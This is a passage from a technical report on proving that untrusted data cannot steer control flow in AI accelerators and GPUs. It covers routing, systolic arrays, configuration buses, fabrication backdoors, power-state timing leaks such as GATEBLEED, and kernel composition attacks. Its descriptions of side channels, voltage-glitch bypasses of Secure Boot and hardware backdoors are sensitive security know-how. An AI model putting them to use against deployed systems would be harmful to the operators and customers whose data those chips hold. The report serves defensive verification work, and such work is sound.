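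This fixes how long the experts run, but two dependences remain. First, the kernel must still move each token to its place, and ordinary address calculations would reveal where it went. Multiplying by a matrix of zeros and ones moves the tokens on a fixed schedule but takes more arithmetic. Second, if an expert is assigned more than 20 tokens, the kernel must drop some. If several customers share the batch, one customer's prompt can therefore change another's answer. A proof about control would not rule this out, because the influence passes through the results.

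Nuriyev and Kulp also suggest random routing and regular changes to the experts' identities. In their tests, replacing some of the observed selections with random ones made the reconstruction less accurate but did not prevent it. These measures make an attack harder but provide no property that a model checker could prove.

If the operator permits routing, the two-copy claim also assumes that both executions select the same experts for every token in every layer, and it requires all other control signals to agree. In taint logic, the engineer clears the taint on the selected expert numbers. With either method, a separate proof should show that each number is between 0 and n − 1 and that the kernel converts it into the address of an approved weight block. The exception must cover only the expert numbers, not the probabilities used to select them, because exempting the probabilities would also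 allow them to affect control flow in other ways.

### Overflow checks, stop tokens and accepted drafts

Training with 16-bit numbers can produce values too large to represent. A common safeguard checks the gradients (the proposed changes to the weights) after each step. If any of them has overflowed, the software skips the update and reduces a scale factor for later steps. This decision conveys at most one bit per step, but anyone who supplies training data might be able to cause a skip deliberately.

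This dependence is easy to remove. The chip can compute the update every time, then use a multiplexer to store either the new weight or the old one. The same operations run in both cases, as they do in a ReLU. Multiplying an unwanted update by zero would not work, because zero times infinity is NaN in standard floating-point arithmetic. The scale factor also has to remain ordinary data, because the dependence returns if the host reads it to decide what to launch next.

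A model ends its answer with a stop token. After each step, the host usually checks whether the newest token is the stop token and, if not, launches another step. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, there are up to 1,024 possible lengths, so the length reveals at most 10 bits. An operator could hide the length by always running all 1,024 steps, but most of that work would be wasted when the answer is short. Rounding the number of steps up to a multiple of 64 leaves 16 possible step counts, which reveal at most 4 bits. Rounding doesn't help if the service sends tokens to the customer as they appear and somebody can watch the connection.

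Each step can satisfy noninterference on the accelerator even though the number of steps depends on the data. Servers also often fill a free place in the batch as soon as an answer ends, so the length of one customer's answer can affect when another's begins. Both effects belong in a claim about the host software or in the operator's list of accepted flows.

Speculative decoding adds a similar dependence. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together and keeps those that match its own predictions. If the draft has four tokens, the large model can accept zero to four, so each round has five possible outcomes, or about 2.3 bits. NVIDIA recommends Groq 3 chips for the drafting and GPUs for the checking. The drafting chip can therefore follow a fixed schedule while the number of rounds still depends on the text.

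### Configuration buses

Besides the computation itself, data can reach control through the circuits that software uses to configure the chip. *MERCURY* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2023) describes how a driver on the host configures NVDLA, an open-source accelerator from Nvidia. The driver writes the settings for each layer into NVDLA's registers, and the accelerator raises an interrupt when the task is finished. Every functional block has two sets of registers, so the driver can prepare the next layer while the current one runs.

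These writes pass through a module called the CSB master. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined this module with the help of a language model. Each request has 50 bits: a 16-bit address, 32 bits of data, one bit that distinguishes writes from reads, and one bit that shows whether the sender expects a reply to a write. No field identifies the sender. In the RTL, the signal that accepts requests is permanently 1.

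The team sent 31 requests in simulation. Thirty of them, 29 writes and one read, reached the accelerator's internal units without a check of the sender's privileges. The module also accepted the remaining request, whose address belongs to no unit, and passed it to a dummy destination. Hasan and colleagues limit their conclusion to this module. A complete chip may block untrusted requests before they reach it, so the result does not show that products containing NVDLA are vulnerable.

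The missing field matters more for a proof than the number of requests. Without it, the module can't distinguish a trusted write from an untrusted one with the same contents, so nobody can prove from its RTL alone that only the host configures the accelerator. The engineer can either extend D to include the interconnect and prove that untrusted units can't reach this bus, or put the condition in A and name the party that guarantees it. Hasan and colleagues suggest three remedies: access control in the interconnect, a sender label in each request, or an acceptance signal that depends on an authorisation check. With either of the last two, an engineer could prove the property at the module itself, provided that an untrusted sender can't forge its label or authorisation.

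An unauthorised write to the second set of registers may have no visible effect until the current layer ends and the accelerator switches sets. A bounded check that covers only part of one layer could miss it. An inductive proof that treats both sets as trusted state would catch the write when it arrives.

### Management processors on the die

Large AI chips also contain small processors that manage the rest of the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites reports that every Nvidia GPU has 10 to 40 RISC-V cores. Some of them form the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the driver on the host and reportedly has full access to the GPU, including its memory controllers. A proof about the matrix units gives little assurance if untrusted data can cause one of these cores to change the units' instructions or settings.

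Petrie and Aarne add that the security logic on these cores appears to be formally verified. That would be encouraging, but verifying the security software doesn't prove that data can't alter control flow in the hardware it runs on. Methods such as µCFI suit small RISC-V cores and could in principle provide that proof if Nvidia applied them to its own designs. The firmware needs its own analysis because it has to branch on the messages it receives. That analysis would check which messages can contain values from a prompt or a tensor, and whether any of those values can select an address, a command or a length.

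The engineer could simplify the problem by treating the management cores as part of the trusted host. The claim would then assume that these cores issue the same commands in both executions, and a separate proof would show that tensor data can't reach their instruction memories or mailboxes. Status messages need particular care because they can let data influence control flow even if no tensor value enters a core. For example, a core might read a performance counter that varies with the number of zeros in the data, then adjust the schedule.

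Network controllers are another entry point because, as Petrie and Aarne note, they can access an accelerator's memory without going through its compute units. The claim's assumption about which other devices can write to memory must therefore cover them too.

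## How the effort compares with verifying a general-purpose processor

An accelerator for dense matrix arithmetic should be easier to verify than a processor that executes instructions out of order. It rarely executes instructions speculatively, and it gives data few legitimate ways to influence control. Much of this advantage disappears if the accelerator skips zeros, looks up addresses or lets several engines compete for memory. GPUs present most of the same difficulties as a general-purpose processor, and they also run thousands of threads. The evidence comes from small open designs, and often from proofs of other properties. Nobody appears to have published a proof that data cannot affect any of the control state in a production training chip.

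### Ten factors

The "dense accelerator" column describes chips like VTA or Gemmini, an open-source design from Berkeley that multiplies matrices in a grid of identical cells.

| Factor | Out-of-order processor | Dense accelerator | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculation and reordering | Extensive | Little or none | Little speculation, but instructions can finish out of order |
| Caches | Several levels | Mostly buffers managed by software | Caches and managed buffers |
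| Instructions | Dozens to hundreds | 4 in VTA, 11 in Gemmini | As many as a processor, plus thread scheduling |
| Permitted branches on data | Common | None in dense layers | Common, and each thread can branch differently |
| Arithmetic | A small share of the logic | Most of the logic | A large share |
| Replication | A few cores | Hundreds or thousands of identical cells | Many identical cores |
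| Memory | Code, addresses and data mixed | Large buffers, some holding only tensors | Code, addresses and data mixed |
| Concurrency | Many instructions in flight | A few engines linked by queues | Thousands of threads |
| Interconnect | Cores share caches and memory | Engines share memory ports | Cores share caches and memory |
| Access to the design | Several open cores | Open research designs, closed products | A few open research designs, closed products |

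The number of permitted flows probably affects the effort most. Programs have to branch on data, so a processor can't be data-oblivious in the strict sense that Deutschmann and colleagues use, and the engineer has to work out which operations to exclude. µCFI permits branches but needs a second kind of taint logic for them, and the engineer has to tag about six signals by hand in each core.

A dense accelerator could satisfy the strict definition. According to *Data-Oblivious ML Accelerators using Hardware Security Extensions* (2024), Gemmini introduces no data-dependent control flow, whereas accelerators that skip zeros or branch on the chip do. *FastPath* shows that this difference can affect the verification effort, since it left engineers 19 items to inspect in a small processor and none in a SHA-512 circuit.

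Caches complicate the proof less than might be expected. A cache makes the time of a memory access depend on earlier addresses, but if untrusted data never affect an address, they can't affect the cache's timing either, and the engineer can treat the cache as a black box. If a prompt determines even one lookup address, however, it can affect the timing of later, unrelated operations through the cache. Software-managed buffers usually avoid this problem because their access time doesn't depend on earlier accesses.

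### Systolic arrays

Gemmini and Google's TPUs use a systolic array, a grid in which each cell multiplies, adds and passes numbers to its neighbours. *ArrayFlex* (2022) describes a common arrangement in which each cell holds a weight, activations enter from the left and results leave at the bottom. The first activation reaches the last of C columns after C − 1 cycles (127 cycles for 128 columns), whatever its value.

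Suppose an array has 128 by 128 cells, each with a 32-bit accumulator:

- Cells: 128 × 128 = 16,384
- Accumulator bits: 16,384 × 32 = 524,288
- Accumulator bits in a two-copy proof: 2 × 524,288 = 1,048,576
- Extra bits with one taint bit per accumulator: 16,384

The accumulators alone hold about as many bits as the whole BOOM processor. A second copy of them adds 32 times as many bits as the taint logic does. But if no control signal depends on an accumulator, a backward search from the sinks never reaches the accumulators, and the engineer can delete them from what the solver must check.

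If the cells also pass control signals along, the engineer can prove a fact about one cell and reuse it for all 16,384. The fact is UPEC-DIT's one-tick property, applied to a single cell: if the control registers and control inputs match in the two copies, they must still lead to matching control after the tick, whatever the weights, activations and sums. The control inputs might be a valid bit and a signal that tells the cell whether to load a weight or multiply. Two copies of one cell contain only 64 accumulator bits. To extend the result to the whole array, the engineer must still prove the following:

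- Every cell is an instance of the verified module with the same settings. Cells at the edge of the grid sometimes differ.
- Each control input comes from a neighbour's control output or from the array's controller, and never from a data output.
- The controller sends the same control signals in both copies in every cycle.
- No circuit outside the array turns a result into a control decision.

The rest follows by induction over cycles. If all the control registers in the grid agree in one cycle and the controller sends matching signals, they agree in the next cycle too. This assumes that registers separate neighbouring cells, as they normally do in a systolic array.

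An overflow flag shows how the composition can fail. Suppose each cell raises a flag when its sum is too large, and the array combines the flags into an interrupt. If the engineer labels the flag as data, the cell passes verification, but the proof of the surrounding circuit must then fail because data reach the interrupt. If the engineer labels it as control, the cell fails verification.

Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLift*, used replication in a similar way to prove a different property. Their tool extracts the behaviour of each instruction from an accelerator's RTL and simplifies the description. For a Gemmini cell, they proved that the simplified arithmetic matches the extracted version for all 2^60 input combinations. The proof took about 25 milliseconds and applies to every identical cell, so the proof time doesn't grow with the array. Extraction takes longer for larger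 arrays, because the tool unrolls the circuit for 2n + 4 cycles for an n by n array. That is 36 cycles for the 16 by 16 array they used and would be 260 for a 128 by 128 array.

The full process took 1.3 seconds for a cell and 5,250 seconds for the controller, the unit that controls matrix multiplication. Simplification removed 93 percent of the cell's description but only 24 percent of the controller's, which consists largely of instruction decoding and address calculation. These times don't predict how long an information-flow proof would take, but they suggest that the controller would be the harder part. Once replication covers the array, the remaining control unit may be as hard to verify as a small processor. Gemmini also receives its instructions from an ordinary Rocket processor core, so a claim about the complete system has to cover a processor anyway, as it does for chips with management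 cores.

Support for sparse matrices would increase the controller's share. Gao and colleagues expect that in a sparse accelerator their tool would still recognise the multiplications and additions, but would leave the logic for merging indices and sequencing descriptors at the level of individual bits. Zeros in the data determine addresses and timing in that same logic.

### Fixed-function inference engines

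The modules of VTA and NVDLA have few instructions, but they run in parallel and wait for one another. A proof therefore has to cover the queues and signals between them.

Wu, Xie and Yang proved in *Certifying Sequential Consistency of Machine Learning Accelerators* that this parallel execution gives the right final state. In their model, pairs of modules exchange data through a shared buffer. The producer waits until there is room, writes its data and sends a "valid" message. The consumer replies once it has read the data.

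The theorem states that running a valid list of instructions in parallel leaves the accelerator in the same state as running them one at a time. The proof is by induction on the length of the list. For VTA, the model and the property took 1,788 lines to write down, and the proof took 14,274, about eight times as many. Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, checked everything in about 35 minutes. Wu and colleagues did not write a machine-checked proof for NVDLA, but they argue that its design follows the same pattern, so the method should apply.

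The theorem doesn't show that data have no effect on control. If VTA's multiplier finished early on zeros, it would send its "valid" message sooner, but the final state would be the same. The team also described the model's modules and queues by hand, so a mistake in VTA's RTL could go unnoticed. The host or compiler must guarantee that a valid list can run to completion and that different modules use separate locations in main memory.

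The theorem could still support a data-independence proof. An engineer could use the simpler one-at-a-time version to prove which memory locations a program changes, then transfer that result to the parallel version. Timing would need a separate proof.

Timing is harder to isolate when engines share a memory port. Suppose a matrix engine has priority over a DMA engine, and the DMA engine requests the port in cycle 10. If the matrix engine requests it in the same cycle, the DMA engine waits until cycle 11. If the matrix engine skips a zero weight and makes its request in cycle 9 instead, the DMA engine can use the port in cycle 10. The weights therefore change the DMA engine's timing, even though it never handles them.

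A proof for the DMA engine alone would have to assume that the port grants its requests in the same cycles in both copies. The proof for the arbiter would establish this from the requests the arbiter receives. The engineer can join the two proofs by induction over cycles, as with the cells of an array, but different engines need different facts. The three person-months spent on the OpenTitan crossbar give some idea of the work.

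Arithmetic units add little difficulty to the proof if each has a fixed delay, because the valid signal then passes through a chain of registers and doesn't depend on the operands. The proof is harder when a unit's control logic inspects its operands, as in the floating-point multiplier for which no method tried on the SecIC3 benchmark found a proof. Inference engines that use only 8-bit integers can avoid floating-point units, but training chips generally can't.

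### GPUs

A GPU runs the same instruction for a group of threads called a warp, each with its own data. If the threads take different paths at a branch, the hardware splits the warp and rejoins it later. A branch has two possible outcomes in an ordinary program, but 2^4 = 16 in a warp of four threads. The pattern of active threads becomes part of the control state, and the hardware allows data to determine it.

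Data can also affect timing through the memory coalescer, which combines the threads' memory requests when their addresses are close together. Requests to four neighbouring addresses may need only one memory transfer, instead of the four needed for scattered addresses. If a kernel computes addresses from a prompt, the prompt can therefore affect the kernel's running time even without a cache.

Among these examples, the most complete formal proof for GPU hardware is in Lee's MIT master's thesis, *Modular Deductive Verification of a GPU Hardware Implementation* (2026). Lee designed a GPU called Mangrove, whose instruction set is RISC-V plus six instructions for managing warps. Lee used Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the hardware follows its instruction set whenever the number of warps and the number of threads per warp are both powers of two greater than one.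 Like a proof for one cell of an array, this proof doesn't have to be repeated for each size.

Lee first proved, independently of the memory system, that the core behaves as if it ran one instruction at a time, and then added a specification of the memory. The final theorem covers a series of kernels. If the host loads data that satisfy each kernel's stated conditions, the results it downloads satisfy that kernel's guarantees.

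Lee proved that a 22-instruction kernel for adding two vectors always finishes and writes the correct sums. The kernel's loop test compares an index with the vector length, and its memory addresses depend on the index and the vectors' locations. The numbers being added don't reach the branch or the addresses, so they can't affect control flow at the level of the program.

The hardware proof doesn't extend this conclusion to timing. The specification doesn't include clock cycles, so a version of Mangrove that ran faster on zeros would also satisfy it. The specification also allows warps to run in different orders. As Clarkson and Schneider's example showed, hardware can make such a choice based on secret data and still meet its specification.

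Mangrove is also much simpler than a training GPU, with one core and no data cache. The proof treats the arithmetic, floating-point and branch units as parameters, so their circuits still need verification. Even so, when run on a reprogrammable chip, Mangrove performed comparably to Vortex, an open-source GPU, on programs that mainly do arithmetic.

Most other formal work on GPUs concerns software. GPUVerify, which one of its developers describes in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), checks kernels for data races, where two threads access the same memory location without synchronisation and at least one of them writes to it. The team chose this narrow property so that the tool could work almost automatically, but fragile solvers still caused problems. Race checks would complement Lee's proof, which gives no guarantee for a kernel with a data race.

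Researchers mainly rely on tests to check the hardware itself. *SIMT-Aware Lockstep Verification and Functional-Coverage Closure Methodology for an Open-Source RISC-V GPGPU* (2026) describes FuzzGPU as the first tool to test GPU RTL with automatically generated programs. FuzzGPU compared two open designs, Vortex and Ventus, with software simulators of their instruction sets. It found 20 previously unknown bugs, at least one in a simulator, and its developers obtained ten CVE entries. Most of these bugs concern functional correctness, but they suggest that even small open GPUs are not yet mature enough for a proof to be easy.

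### A small enclave with a complete proof

Designers can reduce the work by limiting how much of the chip has to be trusted. *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* applies this approach to Sequestered Encryption, a small hardware unit inside a processor that computes on encrypted data. The unit decrypts its operands, performs one operation and encrypts the result. The rest of the processor and all the software handle only encrypted values, so keeping the data secret doesn't require verifying them.

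The verified prototype has 14 instructions, and none of them branches or accesses memory. To choose between two results based on a secret, a program computes both and selects one with a conditional move, much as a ReLU selects its output. The team proved by hand that no program made from the secure instructions leaks a secret if the hardware has certain properties. They then used a commercial tool to check those properties in the RTL.

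The sources are the decrypted values and the key, and the sinks are the unit's result and its valid signal. Once encryption is complete, the team declassifies the result by replacing the ciphertext with a free input in the model. In the secure designs, this leaves no path from a secret to an output, and the tool only has to trace the wires to confirm this.

| Version | Register bits | Result | Time |
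|---|---|---|---|
| AES with one shared round | 1,412 | Proved | 0.1 seconds |
| Default | 6,544 | Proved | 0.1 seconds |
| With a cache of decrypted values | 12,784 | Proved | 0.1 seconds |
| Shared-round AES that exposes unfinished encryption | 1,412 | Leak found | 109.4 seconds |
| Multiplier that finishes early on zero | 6,737 | Leak found | 63.3 seconds |
| Cache that sorts values by sign | 12,752 | Leak found | 402.4 seconds |
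| RSA with key-dependent timing | 4,328 | Leak found | 0.1 seconds |

The largest secure version took no longer to verify than the smallest, so the design's structure mattered more than its size. The team doesn't claim that the method extends beyond small enclaves of this kind. The proof assumes that the random number generator and key exchange are trustworthy.

An AI chip could hardly use the same scheme for every multiplication, because each encrypted value takes up 128 bits, 16 times as many as an 8-bit weight, and every operation needs decryption and encryption. The scheme also protects secrets but not control flow, since an attacker who supplies a ciphertext can still influence the surrounding processor if ordinary instructions use it in a branch or an address. But an accelerator could adopt the instruction design without the encryption. If no instruction that handles tensors can choose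 an address or the next instruction, much of the proof may consist of tracing wires.

### Access and cost

Formal verification requires knowledge of a design's internals, so an outside team can't do it for a closed commercial chip without the manufacturer's help. The team needs a formal description of the hardware's behaviour as well as open RTL. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (2026) identifies only three machine learning accelerators with open formal descriptions: FlexASR, HLSCNN and VTA.

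Existing descriptions can also be wrong. A handwritten specification of Gemmini described its three load units as sharing one set of five configuration registers, but Gao and colleagues found that each unit has its own set. An engineer who listed the control state from that specification would have missed 10 of the 15 registers. Labelling every register as control at the start, as UPEC-DIT does, avoids this mistake.

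The best available estimates of effort come from *Formal Security Verification of Hardware* (Kunz, Stoffel and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's Cyberagentur, which funds cybersecurity research. In industrial case studies, proving a design's entire function took about one person-month per 2,000 lines of RTL. At that rate, the 8,500 lines of the SCARV processor would take a little over four person-months, and a design with 130,000 lines would take 65, or more than five person-years.

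This rate implies relatively little work for accelerators, since a large array needs hardly more source code than a small one. An information-flow proof should also take less work than a full functional proof because it can ignore most of the arithmetic. But the case studies didn't include the queues and shared memory of a modern training chip, so multiplying such a chip's line count by this rate would give only a rough estimate.

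Kunz and colleagues also estimated what it would cost to develop better methods:

| Research goal | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality in in-order processor cores | 5 |
| Extension to out-of-order cores, without functional proofs | 2 more |
| Confidentiality in medium-sized systems-on-chip | 6 |
| Integrity in medium-sized systems-on-chip | 4 |
| Extension of integrity to complex systems-on-chip | 4 more |
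| Combining proofs across modules and software | 5 |

These figures are research budgets, not the cost of verifying one chip. The low figure for out-of-order cores is especially easy to misread because it excludes functional verification, which the researchers call an unsolved problem and don't price. The researchers also helped develop UPEC, one of the approaches such funding would support.

Manufacturers already spend heavily on verification but still miss some serious errors. Critical bugs reach the first manufactured chips in more than 85 percent of hardware projects, according to 2024 Siemens figures cited in slides from Stanford's High Assurance Computer Architectures Lab. The lab proposes breaking large verification tasks into many small ones, with AI doing some of the work.

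The 2023 labour estimates may already be too high, because AI can now write proof scripts. Lee used generative AI extensively to write the scripts for Mangrove, including those for its memory behaviour, and Rocq checked the results. Lee still wrote the specifications and the relations between the hardware and its specification by hand, and corrected them when the AI pointed out errors that made a proof impossible.

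## From a proved design to a trusted chip in a data centre

A proof about RTL covers only the source text of the design. Before anyone can rely on it in a data centre, software tools must turn that text into a layout, a factory must manufacture the layout faithfully, and firmware, drivers and kernels must use the chip as the proof assumed. Any of these steps can let data influence control again, even though the proof about the RTL is still correct.

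### From RTL to layout

Synthesis tools translate the RTL into a netlist, a list of gates and the wires connecting them, and other tools then turn the netlist into the layout. Noninterference concerns only the values of inputs and outputs, so it also holds for the netlist if the netlist produces the same outputs as the RTL in every cycle, given the same inputs. Chip companies routinely check this with an equivalence checker, a formal tool that matches the registers in the two descriptions and proves that the logic between them agrees.

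A synthesis tool can still break the claim and pass the equivalence check. RTL may leave a value unspecified, for example the next index after an operation code that should never occur. The tool may then use whatever logic takes the fewest gates, even if that logic reads a data register. The check still passes because the RTL allowed any value there. This is the refinement problem that Clarkson and Schneider described. To rule it out, the engineer must let the model checker assign the unspecified value independently in each copy, or repeat the proof on the netlist.

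Engineers also add circuits after they finish the RTL. For factory testing, they usually connect the registers into long chains so a tester can shift bits in and out. In this test mode, a weight can pass through the control registers. The proof therefore assumes that test mode is off, and somebody has to show that no software can turn it on.

An outsider who distrusts the chip's designer can't simply trust the equivalence check. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper on how states could check each other's AI projects, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider rerunning the design tools and comparing the results. But the results can vary between runs, and running the tools on a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. The alternative is to scan a finished chip and reconstruct its circuit. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned layout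 with its source code as an open research problem.

### Changes in the factory

Someone with access to the manufacturing process could add a few gates that copy a data bit into an address whenever a rare value appears. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn that such a backdoor can bypass every other security mechanism. Their *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI laboratories that expect attacks from the most capable states, asks buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, for instance by checking that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Such tests can expose a missing feature but are unlikely to activate a backdoor that responds to one value in four billion.

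Physical inspection is more thorough. A laboratory removes the chip's layers one at a time and images each with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues write that they know of no non-destructive way to image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading-edge chip, and no way to prove that two such chips are identical. Finding no tampering in a sample of chips therefore supports only a statistical conclusion about the rest.

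Suppose an attacker has altered 100 chips in a delivery of 10,000. Inspecting 300 at random gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the attacker has altered only one, the chance is 3 percent. Sampling is useful when an attack needs many altered chips, but Harack and colleagues point out that a single chip may be enough if it can join a trusted group and read the other chips' data.

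Inspection can be slow, because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest stripping several chips to different depths and scanning them at the same time. They also suggest scanning only the most important parts, such as a security module. To check a claim about control flow, the laboratory could start with the sequencers and DMA engines, but it would still have to look for extra wires entering them from elsewhere.

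### Faults

In RTL, a register stores exactly what the gates computed, but in a physical chip a particle strike or a dip in the supply voltage can change a bit. In the fixed-time dot-product unit, a flip that turns index from 0 into 2 ends a four-element operation two cycles early. Random flips rarely reveal anything about the weights, but they can send a write to the wrong address. A program can also cause flips by repeatedly reading one row of DRAM, which can disturb neighbouring rows. Because of this effect, called Rowhammer, reads at addresses computed from untrusted data might corrupt instructions stored nearby.

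Attackers can cause faults on purpose. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on Secure Boot, the mechanism that checks whether firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. The attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage during the check so that it wrongly passes. Designers can defend against this by making the chip run the check more than once, either in sequence or in parallel, and compare the results.

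An engineer can include some faults in the proof by letting the model checker flip any one register bit at any time. The engineer then has to prove that the circuit raises an alarm before a wrong control signal leaves it. This proof covers only a single flip, and a voltage glitch can disturb many registers at once, so the chip also needs sensors and physical protection.

### Power states and GATEBLEED

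RTL describes timing in clock cycles, but an observer measures it in seconds. Hertzbleed, an attack on ordinary processors, exploits chips that lower their clock frequency when they draw too much power. Because power draw depends on the data, two runs can take the same number of cycles but different amounts of time.

Power gating causes a related problem. To save energy, a chip cuts power to idle circuits, which then take time to wake. *GATEBLEED* timed one matrix multiplication on Intel's AMX unit, an accelerator built into Xeon processor cores, after pauses of different lengths. It found five distinct delays, about 50 cycles when the unit had just been used and 600, 6,000, 9,000 and 20,000 cycles after progressively longer pauses. Changing the numbers in the matrices did not affect these delays. They also remained when the clock frequency was fixed, which rules out Hertzbleed as the cause.

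The delays can reveal whether an example was in a model's training data. The attack's target was a 24-layer Transformer that stops after layer 12 if it is confident enough. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so how much the model uses AMX depends on whether it has seen the input before. The attacker times a multiplication on the same core, and a slow result means the model has not used AMX recently. Without seeing the model's output, the attack identified 78 percent of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the others. Its overall accuracy was 81 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

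Making both paths take the same time does not hide which one ran. In a small image classifier, the early exit and the full path took essentially the same time, so timing the model would have revealed little, but the state of the AMX unit still distinguished them in 99.7 percent of 20,000 trials.

If Intel's engineers had proved from the RTL that a matrix unit's operands never affect its "done" signal, the proof could easily have missed this leak. Designers usually describe power switching in a separate file, so the RTL alone may show a unit that is always on. A normal two-copy proof would still miss the leak if the design included the power controller. The delay depends on the time since the last multiplication, and that time is the same in both copies because they receive the same instructions in the same cycles. The leak arises because software decides, based on data, whether to multiply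 at all.

Checking a claim like AutoCC's, about what one user leaves behind for the next, could detect it. The two copies would first run different programs and then receive the same multiplication. One might finish in 50 cycles and the other in 20,000. The model would have to include the power controller, and a bounded search that starts from reset would have to run long enough for the unit to enter its sleep state.

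Operand values can also affect timing in some power states. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) used value-dependent AMX timing to recover the sparsity of the weights attached to 64 inputs within 50 minutes. According to *GATEBLEED*, this difference appears in the AMX unit's lowest power state. A proof that models only the fully powered unit could therefore be correct for that state and still miss this timing difference. On Nvidia's A100, Asher and colleagues measured a mean difference of 10,000 cycles between operands, though moving data from outside the chip weakens that leak.

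The *GATEBLEED* team also measured what it costs to make the AMX delay independent of earlier use:

| Fix | Extra power | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the unit fully powered | 12% | None from waking up |
| Hold it in the first power-saving state | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Hold it in the second state | 5% | 11.1% |
| Hold it in the deepest state | None | 35% |
| Reset it whenever the core changes programs, under 10 times a second | Under 2% | Under 2% |
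| The same, about 1,000 times a second | 11.6% | 30% |

The team prefers resetting as a fix because most workloads don't switch often. Resetting protects one program from another, but a model's own response time can still depend on its data. In June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update that deals with the longest delays.

### Firmware and the host

Firmware often controls the settings that a proof assumes, such as whether a data-independent timing mode is on. A signature shows who approved the firmware, but the approved code may still copy a value from a tensor into a configuration register. Baker and colleagues add that during a secure boot the firmware in effect verifies itself, so malicious firmware might report that it is sound. They suggest scanning the memory that holds the earliest boot code, using the same destructive methods as for the hardware. Manufacturers often burn this code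 permanently into the chip, so any flaw in it remains for the life of the chip.

The driver and operating system on the host matter because they choose the lengths, addresses and launch times that the proof assumes are equal in both copies. Linux has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. Some hypervisors, which keep several operating systems apart on one machine, have only tens of thousands of lines. Baker and colleagues think that an operating system written only for this purpose could also be small enough to verify. One precedent is seL4, a general-purpose operating system kernel whose implementation was proved correct in 2009.

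Confidential computing lets a remote customer check some of these layers. The hardware protects the customer's code and data from the machine's operator and signs a report of the software it has loaded, a step called attestation. If the report includes the chip's settings, the customer can confirm that those settings match the proof's assumptions. But attestation only identifies the code and doesn't show that it is free of unwanted flows. The AMX delays were also visible even inside SGX, Intel's protected environment.

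Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators offer confidential computing. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Blackwell, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected environment in the host's processor. Any claim about the system therefore has to assume that this processor is trustworthy, and a general-purpose CPU is difficult to verify. They want the accelerator to control its own memory isolation, so that even a fully compromised host cannot override it. They also note that vendors don't claim their commercial products withstand physical attacks.

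### Kernels that are safe only on their own

A correct chip has to execute a kernel that branches on a tensor value, so each kernel needs its own proof that its branches, memory addresses and loop counts don't depend on untrusted data.

This proof should cover the machine code. A programmer may write a ReLU as "if x is negative, use 0", which a compiler can translate into either a branch or a select instruction. Both give the same result, but only with the branch does the sequence of executed instructions depend on x. Changing the compiler version can therefore invalidate a proof about the source code.

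Existing work on GPU kernels supplies parts of such a proof. GPUVerify checks for races, which matter because they let thread timing affect results that a later kernel might use as addresses. Lee's proof for Mangrove connects a kernel to the hardware that runs it. Neither method checks that tensor data cannot affect branches or addresses, but a two-copy proof of the machine code could. The two copies would receive different tensors, and the proof would require each thread to take the same branches and use the same addresses in both.

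Even if every kernel has a proof, a compromised host can run the kernels in a harmful order. Suppose one kernel copies a block of weights into a scratch buffer, always at the same addresses. Another reads a list of row numbers from a buffer and fetches those rows from a table. The second kernel's proof allows the addresses to depend on the list, because the list is supposed to come from a trusted program. If the host passes the scratch buffer to the second kernel as its list, the secret weights determine which addresses the chip reads.

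Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and require laboratories to prevent it on accelerators that hold their most valuable models. They say that current products lack a mechanism for this and suggest two approaches. Firmware could accept operations only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also excludes the host processor from the trusted part of the system. Or the laboratory could run only fused kernels, which combine many operations into one program, and verify that these don't leak data alone or in combination.

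Fusing kernels reduces the number of combinations. With 200 small kernels there are 40,000 ordered pairs, counting a kernel followed by itself, and 8 million sequences of three. With four fused kernels there are 16 pairs and 64 sequences of three. Thiergart and colleagues note that this option doesn't need the chip vendor's help, but it makes the laboratory's software more complicated. A fused kernel is also longer, so its proof may be harder.

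If each buffer is labelled as trusted or untrusted, there is no need to check every sequence of kernels. Each kernel's proof would list the inputs that must be trusted and the outputs that depend on untrusted data. Before each launch, firmware would refuse to use an untrusted buffer where the kernel needs a trusted one. This rule would cover sequences of any length, provided that kernels can't write outside their buffers and the firmware stores the labels where the host can't change them.

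### What outside parties ask for

A manufacturer can run most of these checks itself. But a government that buys chips from a rival, or wants to know what the rival's chips are doing, needs evidence that doesn't depend on the manufacturer's word. Baker and colleagues set out four steps for every layer of the system: disclose the design, confirm that the real system matches it, test it thoroughly, and deal with any flaws.

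Disclosure could mean publishing the design or showing it to inspectors under confidentiality protections. Publishing one secure component isn't sufficient, because it might be a decoy that has no effect on the rest of the chip. For testing, Baker and colleagues propose formal verification of narrow designs, combined with ordinary test cases and attempts by experts to break in. The remaining steps differ from layer to layer:

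| Layer | Confirming that the system matches the design | Dealing with a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, operating system, hypervisor | Secure Boot and a trusted compiler | Install a patch or revoke keys |
| Firmware | Secure Boot, with physical inspection of the memory that holds it | Install a patch if possible; otherwise treat it as a hardware flaw |
| Hardware | Take apart and scan a random sample, or oversee manufacturing | Stop relying on the chip, use another method of verification or revoke keys |

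An RTL proof belongs in the hardware testing step. It is especially relevant if the designer may be hostile, because a chip can match its published design and still contain a backdoor that was designed in.

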